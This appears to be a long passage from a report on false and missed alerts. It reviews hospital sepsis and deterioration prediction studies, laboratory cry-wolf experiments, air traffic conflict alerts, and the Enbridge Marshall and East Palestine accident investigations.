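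Remote screening also failed to help in a randomised trial. In *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, clinicians in a separate room watched for alerts from operating theatres and contacted the staff there. They reported affecting care in 4.6% of the operations assigned to them. Among patients assigned to remote screening, 66.4% avoided low body temperature after surgery, compared with 66.7% of the control group, and the trial found no significant difference in high blood sugar. One likely reason is that few of the alerts concerned temperature or blood sugar. To pass on useful warnings, a screening team needs alerts about the outcome the hospital wants to change. The number of alerts also rose from 18,769 before the hospital changed its records system to 107,376 afterwards, because the new system defined alerts more broadly and updated data more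 often.

### Alerts sent straight to the bedside

Many American hospitals send alerts to the clinicians who are already treating the patient. The best-known source of these alerts is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. In 2021, an external validation at the University of Michigan found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients while raising alerts on 18% of hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations in which the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

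The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order can score well without giving the doctor any new information. In 2022, Epic introduced a second version that changed the method and let each hospital tune the model to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

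| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site and roughly doubled its precision, which had ranged from 7% to 14%. Most alerts were still false, and the site with the highest AUC did not have the highest precision. MetroHealth had a higher AUC than Oregon but lower precision because sepsis was much rarer there, as expected from Bayes' rule. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's.

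The 60% figure is too favourable. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left out sepsis patients who met the criteria during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model could flag only about 42 of every 100 sepsis patients there in time (60% of the remaining 70).

The alert load depends on whether one counts scores or patients. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, and clinicians would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The model flags four to eight patients for each real case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts interruptions, but most of the remaining alerts are false.

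Alerts can also change the record that researchers use to judge them. Wong and colleagues count a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it may count as correct even if the patient had no infection. The sepsis rate did not change after the hospitals adopted the new version, so this effect was probably small. A plant that labels faults from its repair orders could have the same problem. The opposite error was possible at the Blayais power station, where a warning that prevented a shutdown would have counted as false.

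Bedside staff may also stop paying attention to alerts. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and others in which a hospital automated a standard early warning score. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not change, and the nurses, frustrated by too many alerts, largely ignored the score.

### Answered and unanswered alerts

Studies of bedside alerts often compare patients' outcomes by whether staff answered their alerts. Adams and colleagues did this in 2022 for TREWS, a sepsis warning system in use at five hospitals. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. Prompt confirmation may have saved lives, but clinicians may also have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose symptoms were easy to recognise, or on days when they had more time for everyone.

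A Korean trial published in January 2026 has a more serious form of the same weakness. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, studied 35,627 ward admissions at Inha University Hospital over one year. A neural network estimated each patient's risk of cardiac arrest from blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. It raised at least one alert in 2,906 admissions, and staff could see the alerts in the patient's record.

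The researchers split these admissions by whether staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours of the first alert. Staff did so in 1,409 admissions, and 15 patients (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward. In the other 1,497, 31 patients (2.07%) had one. After adjustment, the risk of cardiac arrest was 46% lower in the group that received a response. The in-hospital death rate was also lower in that group, at 1.70% compared with 2.74%.

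Both groups had alerts, so the trial can't show what the software added to ordinary care. It is also poor evidence that responding helped, because patients could enter the response group only if they stayed well enough for long enough to receive a response. If a nurse plans to see a patient three hours after the alert but the patient's heart stops after one hour, the arrest is likely to count against the "no action" group because nobody has responded yet. Epidemiologists call this problem immortal time bias.

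Seven such cases would be enough to explain the result. If responding had no effect, about 22 of the 46 arrests should have been in the group that received a response and 24 in the other. Moving seven from the first group to the second gives the observed 15 and 31. The survival curves have the same bias, because Park and colleagues measured time from the response in the first group and from the alert in the second.

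Staffing also complicates the comparison, because the hospital's response team worked only on weekdays from 07:00 to 18:00, and many patients in the "no action" group were admitted outside those hours, when fewer staff were available. The researchers also lacked data on patients' other illnesses. They calculated that a hidden factor would need to be linked to both the response and cardiac arrest by a risk ratio of about 3.1 to explain the whole effect. That calculation covers hidden differences between patients, but not the misplaced hours before a response. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes the software.

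A better comparison would include every patient who crosses the threshold, whether or not staff respond, as Kaiser's did. Park and colleagues report that several hospitals are running a stepped-wedge trial of this software, in which they start using it one after another in random order. Industrial sites should avoid the same mistake when they review their alerts. If operators inspect equipment mainly on quiet day shifts, inspected equipment will seem to fail less often, even if the inspections achieve nothing.

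### Automatic calls to the emergency team

Samsung Medical Center in Seoul stopped relying on ward staff to call its medical emergency team. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that scores five measurements, such as blood pressure and level of consciousness, whenever a nurse records them. If the total reaches seven, the system texts the team, which should arrive within 10 minutes. In industrial terms this is an alarm, not a learned detector's alert, because the condition and the response are both fixed in advance, but the study still shows what happens when staff don't have to decide whether to call.

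The median time from the first abnormal sign to the call fell from 60 to 34 minutes. Among patients the team saw who had at least seven points, deaths in hospital fell from 38.5% to 27.2%, and unplanned admissions to intensive care fell from 71.8% to 41.2%.

The faster call is believable, but the fall in deaths is harder to interpret. Before the change, the study included only patients whom someone had worried about enough to call the team. Afterwards, it also included patients whom only the score had flagged, and they may have been less ill. The share of visits that ended with only advice rose from 13% to 38%, which fits this explanation. Suppose 38 of 100 patients die before the change, and the system then adds 50 milder cases, of whom five die. The death rate falls from 38% to 29%, although no lives were saved. Na and colleagues still found lower odds of death after adjusting for several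 differences between the patients, but counting deaths among all ward patients would have avoided the problem.

Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, counted all emergency patients on two British wards. Before alerts were automated, 755 patients reached the score at which hospital policy called for the response team, but staff notified the team about only 304 of them. The hospital then installed monitors that sent abnormal readings to nurses' and team members' pagers. Cardiac arrests fell from 14 to two, and the share of patients who died fell from 8.1% to 6.5%, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Staff also received training with the new equipment, and care may have improved for other reasons over the two and a half years of the study.

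American hospitals have since connected a learned score to the same kind of automatic notification. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that use Epic's Deterioration Index. The software updates each patient's score every 15 minutes and notifies the response team when the patient enters the highest-risk category. Mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Automatic notification can still leave staff to decide whether the team visits, and the share of high-risk stays in which a response team was activated rose from 25.3% to only 37.5%.

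### Mixed results on deaths

The effect of deterioration alerts on deaths is uncertain. Pan, Dowding and colleagues (2026), in *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, reviewed 35 studies of wearable and bedside monitors outside intensive care. Of the 12 that measured mortality, five found better survival and seven found no significant change. The evidence on transfers to intensive care was clearer, with ten of 13 studies finding a fall. The false-alert rate was above 40% in seven of the 12 studies that reported it.

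This review is only indirect evidence about learned models because only five of its 35 studies used AI. Twenty-five used fixed limits on single measurements, and five used early warning scores. Counting positive and negative studies also doesn't account for their size. The studies that found no change in mortality each had fewer than 5,000 patients or admissions, and one had only 136, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

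Randomised trials are stronger evidence, but they also disagree. Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Kollef and others in which clinicians received alerts for only some patients. Those patients went home sooner, but deaths and intensive care admissions did not change. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) did find fewer deaths in a trial of 15,965 patients. A neural network analysed heart tracings and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying.

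The largest recent trial tested CONCERN, a learned score based on what nurses write in patients' records. Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system depends on nurses' decisions and expert opinions. It shows the rest of the team that a nurse is worried, often before the patient's vital signs are clearly alarming. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, randomly assigned 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions to the score or usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Hospital stays were also 11% shorter with the score.

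This trial avoids the main problem of the Korean trial because its groups did not depend on who answered an alert. A trial like this needs about 7,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.95% to 0.55%, and more if patients on the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. Most of the studies in the review by Pan and colleagues were far smaller.

### Separating the model from the staff around it

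Even a well-designed trial usually tests a whole programme rather than the model alone. Kaiser introduced its model together with remote nurses, dedicated response nurses, training and a palliative care protocol. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior researcher on the RWJBarnabas study, said "the mortality benefit was not produced by an algorithm" but by the partnership around it. A plant that bought only the software could not expect the same results.

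*Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation* (Narcisse, Ishaq and colleagues, 2025) evaluated five changes at once at Houston Methodist Hospital: wearable sensors, rounds to find high-risk patients, hourly charting, remote intensive care staff, and feedback to nurses on successful catches. The death rate in intensive care fell from 11.6% to 8.4%, but this could be chance, and the difference shrank after adjustment for how ill patients were on arrival. That adjustment may have hidden part of a real benefit, because the programme was meant to get patients to intensive care before they became so ill. Even a clear fall in deaths would not have shown which of the five changes caused it.

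A comparison group observed over the same period helps to rule out general trends. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of a warning system called CHARTwatch, in which researchers compared the change on general medical wards with the change on specialist wards that had no alerts. Subtracting one change from the other removes any improvement that both kinds of ward shared. The result still measures the effect of the programme as a whole, because the general wards received a treatment pathway along with the alerts.

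To measure what the model adds, researchers have to vary the alerts while the staff and protocol stay the same. The Kollef trial came close to this by sending or withholding alerts. A factorial trial would go further and vary both. Suppose it gave these results, in deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients:

| | Usual staff | Dedicated response team |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 200 | 190 |
| Alerts | 198 | 170 |

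Alerts and a response team together prevent 30 deaths. The team alone prevents ten, alerts alone prevent two, and adding alerts at a hospital that already has the team prevents 20. A study that compared only hospitals with both and hospitals with neither would report 30 deaths prevented, but a hospital that then bought the software without hiring the team would prevent only two. To detect the difference of 20 reliably, researchers would need about 5,800 patients in each of the four groups, or 23,000 in total, which is about as many high-risk patients as RWJBarnabas studied.

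Hospitals could run a cheaper study when they replace one model with another. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied switched from Epic's first sepsis model to its second without changing how staff handled alerts. The study did not look at deaths, but if hospitals made this switch in random order, they could learn how much a more accurate model helps patients when the staff and procedures stay the same.

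A single plant has too few accidents for any of these designs to show an effect on them. The plant could still randomly send half of its alerts to central analysts and half to the control room, then compare how soon someone inspects the equipment and how often that person finds a fault. To avoid the mistake in the Korean trial, it would have to count every alert sent to each group, including those nobody answered.

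## Experiments on how people respond to alerts that are often wrong

People who have had many false alarms tend to respond to later ones slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. They usually study it by interrupting students during a demanding computer task with alarms of known precision. These alarms have one meaning and one correct response, so they are more like alarms that engineers define in advance than a learned detector's alerts.

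### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task during which alarms appeared. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered all of them or none.

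Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share p of alarms is true and a person answers a share r of them at random, the share of correct decisions is

rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

When 30% of alarms are true, a person who answers 30% of them at random is right 58% of the time, and one who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. Answering every alarm is still better than ignoring them all if missing a fault is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as responding needlessly, where p is the fraction of alarms that are true. At the 0.3% precision calculated earlier for a plant detector, that ratio is about 330. An operator who matched their response rate to that precision would answer three alarms in a thousand and catch about 0.3% of the real faults the detector had found.

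Group averages can also suggest that people match their response rate to the alerts' accuracy when few of them do. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) asked 56 students to check containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. A red or green light indicated whether each container needed rework, and the students had five seconds to decide whether to send it. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the red lights were correct. In the 10% group, students responded to an average of 16% of all red lights in the second half of the session, which looks like matching.

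Individual results varied more. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. If a plant finds that its operators answer half of all alerts, it should check each shift separately, because one shift may be answering all of them and another none.

### What a quick check changes

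Manzey and colleagues then let other students check each alarm against an image that always showed whether the alarm was correct. They later made the check slower. In a final experiment, they kept the quick check but added a third task, which was to change the plant's coolant.

| Students | Time to check | Other tasks | Behaviour when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No check possible | 1 | Answered 16% of alarms in the second half |
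| 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Checked almost all, and nobody ignored more than 90% |
| 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Mostly checked, though one student in 12 ignored more than 80% |
| 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignored most, and three students in 12 ignored more than 90% |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check the alerts, and partly returned when they had more to do. Almost doubling the time each check took made little difference, so workload seems to matter more than the effort of a single check. This is a reason to send alerts to analysts who have time to investigate them, as Duke Energy does, instead of to an operator who is starting up a plant.

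Checking took time from other work. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check them completed about 19% fewer arithmetic tasks than those who could not. When 90% of alarms were true, students responded to most without checking, but when 90% were false, they checked nearly all of them, although guessing the more likely answer would have been wrong 10% of the time in both cases. The payment scheme penalised misses and needless responses equally, so something else must have made the students more cautious about misses, perhaps the chemical-plant story.

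These results apply to a learned detector only if the operator knows what to check. The students had one image to look at, and it was always correct. When the tank detector reports a mismatch between flow and level, the operator may have to examine two gauges, several valves and the maintenance log, and may still not know whether the alert is right.

### The 70% estimate

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 studies to find out when an imperfect aid is worse than no aid. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports that they put the break-even point at about 70% reliability. Below that, people with the aid diagnosed problems less accurately than people without it. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, so other differences between the studies mattered at least as much.

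The 70% figure is a poor acceptance test for a plant detector because reliability here means the share of all judgments that are correct, including when the detector correctly raises no alert. By this measure, the detector in the earlier calculation is 99.9% reliable, even though 99.7% of its alerts were false. A detector that never raised an alert would score even higher. The 70% figure comes from laboratory tasks in which the researchers made faults common, so that an aid could not score well just by staying silent.

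The break-even point probably also depends on whether people can check the alarms. For the group of Manzey's students who got the fewest true alarms, the system was right in only about 61% of its judgments. The students in that group who could check still made the right decision on 98% of its alarms. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether these students would have done better without the system.

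Schuler's own analysis of 22 studies found that people switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly following them when precision reached about 70%. This is similar to Wickens and Dixon's figure, which answers a different question, but the agreement may be a coincidence because only three of the 22 studies measured checking after alarms.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, taking no action while it is silent. Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms reduce compliance and missed faults reduce reliance. An experiment by Dixon and Wickens, which Schuler describes, broadly supports this. Participants flew simulated missions while an aid monitored for ten system failures and made either five false alarms or five misses. False alarms hurt participants' performance on the monitoring task. Misses hurt their performance on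 the flying tasks, presumably because they spent more time watching the gauges themselves.

A small drop in a signal's accuracy can greatly reduce how much people rely on it. When students in Manzey's experiment could check the signals, they never checked green lights that were right 98% of the time, but checked about 40% of those that were right 93% of the time. The accuracy of red lights had to change much more to alter their behaviour as much.

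False alarms sometimes reduce reliance too. A later study by Dixon and colleagues tested an aid that was right 60% of the time and whose only errors were false alarms. It reduced both compliance and reliance, and its users did worse on a tracking task than participants with no aid. Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* found that when people thought the risk was high, a system prone to false alarms led them to re-check more often after both alarms and silence. Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms reduced reliance. Perceived risk may explain the difference, but the experiments vary in too many other ways to be sure.

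In a plant, the opposite problem may be more common. Operators see every false alert but learn of a missed fault only if it later causes trouble, whereas laboratory participants had much better information about misses. Operators may therefore lose trust in alerts but still assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. They may then stop measuring the tank by hand because they expect the detector to catch a stuck gauge.

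Confidence may also fall faster than it recovers. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which participants identified underwater vessels with an aid whose accuracy changed between 55% and 95%. Participants' use of the aid fell more when its accuracy dropped than it rose when accuracy improved. A burst of false alerts like Duke's during the polar vortex could therefore still reduce operators' confidence after engineers have retrained the model.

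### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from working air traffic controllers. Their computers give a conflict alert when a fixed calculation predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often.

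Controllers often acted before the alert came. They watch the aircraft on radar throughout their shift, so an alert usually concerns a situation they already know about and can check quickly. This fits the laboratory finding that visible raw data reduce the cry-wolf effect, although the study did not remove the data to test this explanation. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the 47% share of false alerts is low compared with what a plant detector would probably produce.

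Other air traffic records show many more unanswered alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Their estimate relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it isn't independent evidence that controllers were right to ignore those alerts.

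A case from West Africa comes closer to the precision expected of a plant detector. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, about one a day, of which experts judged 313 to be false. The results from the five facilities are weak evidence of how controllers would respond under those conditions.

Some false alarms may do less harm because people understand what caused them. Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, studied warnings to drivers about conflicts that the drivers expected to resolve by themselves, as when a car ahead is about to turn off the road. Drivers liked these warnings less than useful ones, but did not think worse of the system as a whole. Their responses still weakened with repetition, so understanding an alarm does more to protect people's opinion of the system than their response to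 it. A plant operator could understand a false alert if the detector showed that a technician had put the gauge into test mode, but not if it showed only a score.

### Graded confidence instead of a single signal

A likelihood display shows how probable a real problem is, usually in three or four grades. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example in which 30% of bags contain a forbidden item and the aid judges 70% of the bags correctly. With a single "Danger" message, half of the flagged bags contain a forbidden item. If the display divides the flagged bags into "Danger" and "Warning", 69% of the "Danger" bags and 41% of the "Warning" bags contain one, so a screener can give the "Danger" bags more attention.

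Several experiments found that grading alerts by likelihood helps. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey), participants trusted a graded alarm more than an on/off alarm, complied with it more and performed better on both tasks. They performed best when they could also check the raw data. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people using a likelihood display answered fewer false alarms and more true ones, especially when they were busy. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk), participants made fewer wrong decisions with four grades than with three or with an on/off alarm.

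Raising the alarm threshold may work as well as using a graded display. *Do we really need more stages?* compared likelihood displays with two on/off alarms, one sensitive and one strict. The four-grade display and the strict alarm both helped people tell real problems from false alarms better than the sensitive alarm did. The strict alarm missed more problems on its own, but it led to the fewest misses by person and machine together. A plant should compare a graded display with a stricter threshold as well as with its existing alarm.

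Zhou found that a likelihood display could even worsen detection. Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. At 90%, students with the likelihood display were worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than both the aid alone and students with the on/off alarm. There were only six students at each level of reliability, and Zhou had excluded another for being less accurate than the aid, which is one of the outcomes the experiment was meant to measure. The result is a reason to test such displays, but it is too weak to justify rejecting them. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* likewise found that people made poor use of an accurate aid that stated how certain it was.

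Neither a learned detector's anomaly score nor a conformal p-value gives the probability of a real problem. To label alerts "likely" or "unlikely", engineers need records of how earlier alerts with similar scores turned out, and a new detector has none.

### Explanations and AI advice

An operator who knows why an alert fired might reject false ones more easily, but a convincing explanation could also make a wrong alert more believable. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* gives some reason for concern about the second possibility, because its participants needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it.

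Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Ninety-two people, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in four groups: one with ordinary alarms, one with prioritised alarms, one with prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and one with all of these plus AI support. The AI detected each fault early and gave its possible consequences and the steps to recover, two fields that the tank detector's alert left empty. Each participant faced a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply, and a cooling fault that caused an alarm flood.

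In the pressure and nitrogen scenarios, people with AI support reacted and recovered faster than those with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. During the alarm flood, the only significant benefit of AI support was that people acknowledged more alarms, which does not show that they controlled the plant better. Prioritising the alarms may have helped more during the flood, because fewer people in the prioritised-alarm group let the reactor overheat than in the group with ordinary alarms. But this was one of 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two such differences would be expected by chance.

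Amazu and colleagues did not vary how often the advice was wrong, so their study can't show whether an explanation helps people reject a false alert. The study also combined early detection, consequences and instructions, so any of them could have produced the faster recovery. Zhou varied the aid's accuracy but gave no reasons for its judgments beyond a red box around the suspicious item.

A useful experiment would give operators the same true and false alerts with and without explanations and report acceptance of each kind separately. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of true alerts from 80% to 90%, and of false ones from 40% to 50%. If 10 of 100 alerts are true, operators catch one more fault and act on nine more false alerts. They trust the detector more, but are hardly any better at telling true alerts from false ones. Researchers who measured only trust or overall acceptance would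 miss this.

### Students and trained crews

Most of these experiments used students, but the high frequency of real faults may limit their relevance more than the participants' lack of training. Even in Manzey's group with the rarest faults, a bad container appeared about every two and a half minutes. The students had also made 100 practice decisions, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then seen a table of the alarm system's true error rates. A crew that faces one real event in months gets almost no such feedback and may see hundreds of false alerts before a true one.

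Experienced crews could do better than students because they know the plant, have procedures and take the consequences seriously. The controllers' results suggest that expertise and constant access to raw data can prevent the cry-wolf effect. But crews could do worse after months without a true alert, which short laboratory sessions can't reproduce. The experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect, such as whether a quick check helps, than for the share of alerts a crew would ignore.

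Testing crews under realistic conditions is difficult because each crew can be surprised only once. If 70% of crews using an existing display responded to the first true alert, and 90% of crews using a better display did, researchers would need about 62 crews in each group to detect the difference reliably. Few companies have that many crews, so several would have to pool their simulator exercises or compare recorded responses across sites, as Wickens and colleagues did for air traffic control.

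## Accident investigations of missed conditions and dismissed warnings

Accident reports record how working crews responded to a warning that mattered, often after years of similar warnings that came to nothing. Protection can fail because nobody wrote a rule for the condition, so no alarm sounds. It can also fail because people explain away a true warning until it seems normal. A pipeline rupture, a train derailment and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia provide examples of both failures, and of a warning that nobody read.

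### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. The control room in Edmonton, Alberta, received a leak alarm within about five minutes, but its staff did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours and restarted the line twice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), attributes 81% of the 843,444 gallons spilled to the restarts.

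Enbridge's leak-detection software used a hydraulic model of the pipe to calculate the expected flow and pressure, then compared them with the measured values. The difference is a residual, as in a learned detector, but the model was based on physics rather than past data. A large enough imbalance set off an alarm. The alarm had a written procedure, but it did not show whether the cause was a leak, a faulty instrument or column separation, in which a pocket of vapour forms where the pressure is too low to keep the pipe full of liquid.

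| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures during a planned shutdown, and three alarms appear within seconds |
| By 6:03 p.m. | The leak alarm sounds |
| 6:05 p.m. | The leak-detection analyst blames column separation |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell |
| 26 July, 4:04 a.m. | Staff restart the line, and leak alarms return within eight minutes |
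| 5:03 a.m. | Staff stop the line |
| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | Staff run the line again, with more leak alarms |
| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager advises against sending someone to look |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker reports oil in a creek |

The first leak alarm cleared within minutes, which reassured the operators. But these alarms always clear when a line shuts down, because there is no flow to compare. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero for the next ten hours.

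The analyst may have been right about column separation, but that did not rule out a leak, because a rupture lets oil drain out and can leave the same kind of vapour pocket. If there had been no leak, pumping should have refilled the pipe and raised the pressure. During the first restart, however, the pressure leaving the Marshall pumping station never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. Under one of Enbridge's procedures, a shortfall of more than 10% counted as a confirmed leak.

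Column separation was also unlikely at this location. It is most common where a pipe crosses high ground, but the land beyond Marshall rises no more than 100 feet before the next station. Staff had attributed three alarms on this line to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall.

### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge already had a rule meant to prevent this mistake. In 1991, its staff attributed signs of a rupture at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, to column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then required a shutdown after any abnormality "for which a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period".

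This wording lets someone stop the clock by offering a reason that nobody has checked. A later procedure partly closed that gap by requiring a shutdown if staff could not clear a suspected column separation within ten minutes. During the first restart, a shift lead instead used an unapproved draft, which started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe. The draft called for that estimate before pumping began, but the shift lead made it afterwards and arrived at about 20 minutes. Even the draft therefore allowed only about 30 minutes of pumping, but the line ran for 59.

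Over the two restarts, staff pumped an average of about 7,500 gallons a minute. If they had stopped the first restart after ten minutes and sent someone to look before trying again, the restarts would have added about 75,000 gallons instead of 683,000, and the total spill would have been just over a quarter of its actual size.

One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. The NTSB compared this with the period before the space shuttle Challenger accident, when repeated departures from the requirements had come to seem normal.

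### Who could have stopped the line

Several people had the authority to shut down the line, refuse a restart or ask for a check:

| Person | What they could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Night-shift operator | Shut down the line for any safety reason | Suspected a leak but followed the analyst and shift leads |
| Leak-detection analyst | Judge whether the software was working | Called the alarms false and suggested more pumping |
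| Shift leads | Alert field staff and have them check for a leak | Relied on the analyst |
| On-call supervisor | Approve or refuse a restart | Accepted the analyst's explanation and approved it |
| Regional manager | Send someone to walk the line | Advised against it because nobody had phoned |

The analyst had no formal authority over the others, but the NTSB concluded that he became the team's leader in practice because he had an explanation. His instructions were to report that the software was unreliable when vapour was present and leave the decision to the operator. But the control room expected him to call each alarm "valid" or "false", and he chose "false", reporting that there was no leak when the software could not rule one in or out.

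The operator doubted this. After the second restart he told a colleague at the terminal that "it looks like a leak" and "something about this feels wrong". The terminal operator had raised the same concern with the analyst and both shift leads, but the analyst, who was busy with other problems, dismissed it. Neither operator had a way to escalate the concern past the people who had already accepted the explanation.

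The regional manager argued that "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice". Residents had already been calling 911 since the previous evening, but firefighters searched for natural gas and found none. The emergency dispatchers didn't contact Enbridge, and nobody in the control room called Marshall to ask whether anyone had noticed anything.

Training had not prepared the staff for this situation. Enbridge trained operators mainly as individuals, and its simulator did not reproduce the leak-detection alarms, so operators practised recognising leaks from pressure changes alone. Few of those involved had ever experienced a rupture.

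The morning operator came closest to solving the problem. He looked back through the pressure records, saw the sudden drop at Marshall and told a shift lead. His colleagues had treated the closure of the Niles pumping station as a complication, but he knew that the line had previously started normally without that station. A learned detector fitted to earlier restarts might have made this comparison soon after 4 a.m., but its alert would probably have gone to the same analyst, who already had an explanation.

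### Bearing temperatures before East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including 11 carrying hazardous materials, and about 2,100 residents had to leave their homes. Detectors beside the track had measured the bearing's temperature throughout the journey. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) lists the last 11 readings:

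| Time | Detector | Train speed (mph) | Degrees F above air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45 p.m. | LaCarne | 44 | 44 |
| 3:19 p.m. | Sandusky | 44 | 41 |
| 3:44 p.m. | Vermilion | 43 | 40 |
| 4:16 p.m. | Olmsted Falls | 26 | 43 |
| 5:14 p.m. | Cleveland | 20 | 25 |
| 5:54 p.m. | Cleveland | 19 | 21 |
| 6:38 p.m. | Twinsburg | 34 | 27 |
| 7:13 p.m. | Rootstown | 30 | 43 |
| 7:47 p.m. | Sebring | 32 | 38 |
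| 8:13 p.m. | Salem | 32 | 103 |
| 8:52 p.m. | East Palestine | 44 | 253 |

The railroad's system radioed the crew only if a bearing was more than 200 degrees above the air temperature. It sent lower-priority warnings to a monitoring desk if a bearing was between 170 and 200 degrees above the air temperature, was 115 degrees hotter than the one at the other end of the axle, or had readings that were trending upwards or had suddenly jumped.

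The reading at Salem set off the warning for a sudden jump 41 minutes before the derailment, so the rule for that condition worked. But only one analyst, working from home, was watching the whole Norfolk Southern network. Three other trains had set off the most serious kind of alarm at about the same time, and the analyst did not notice the warning from Salem.

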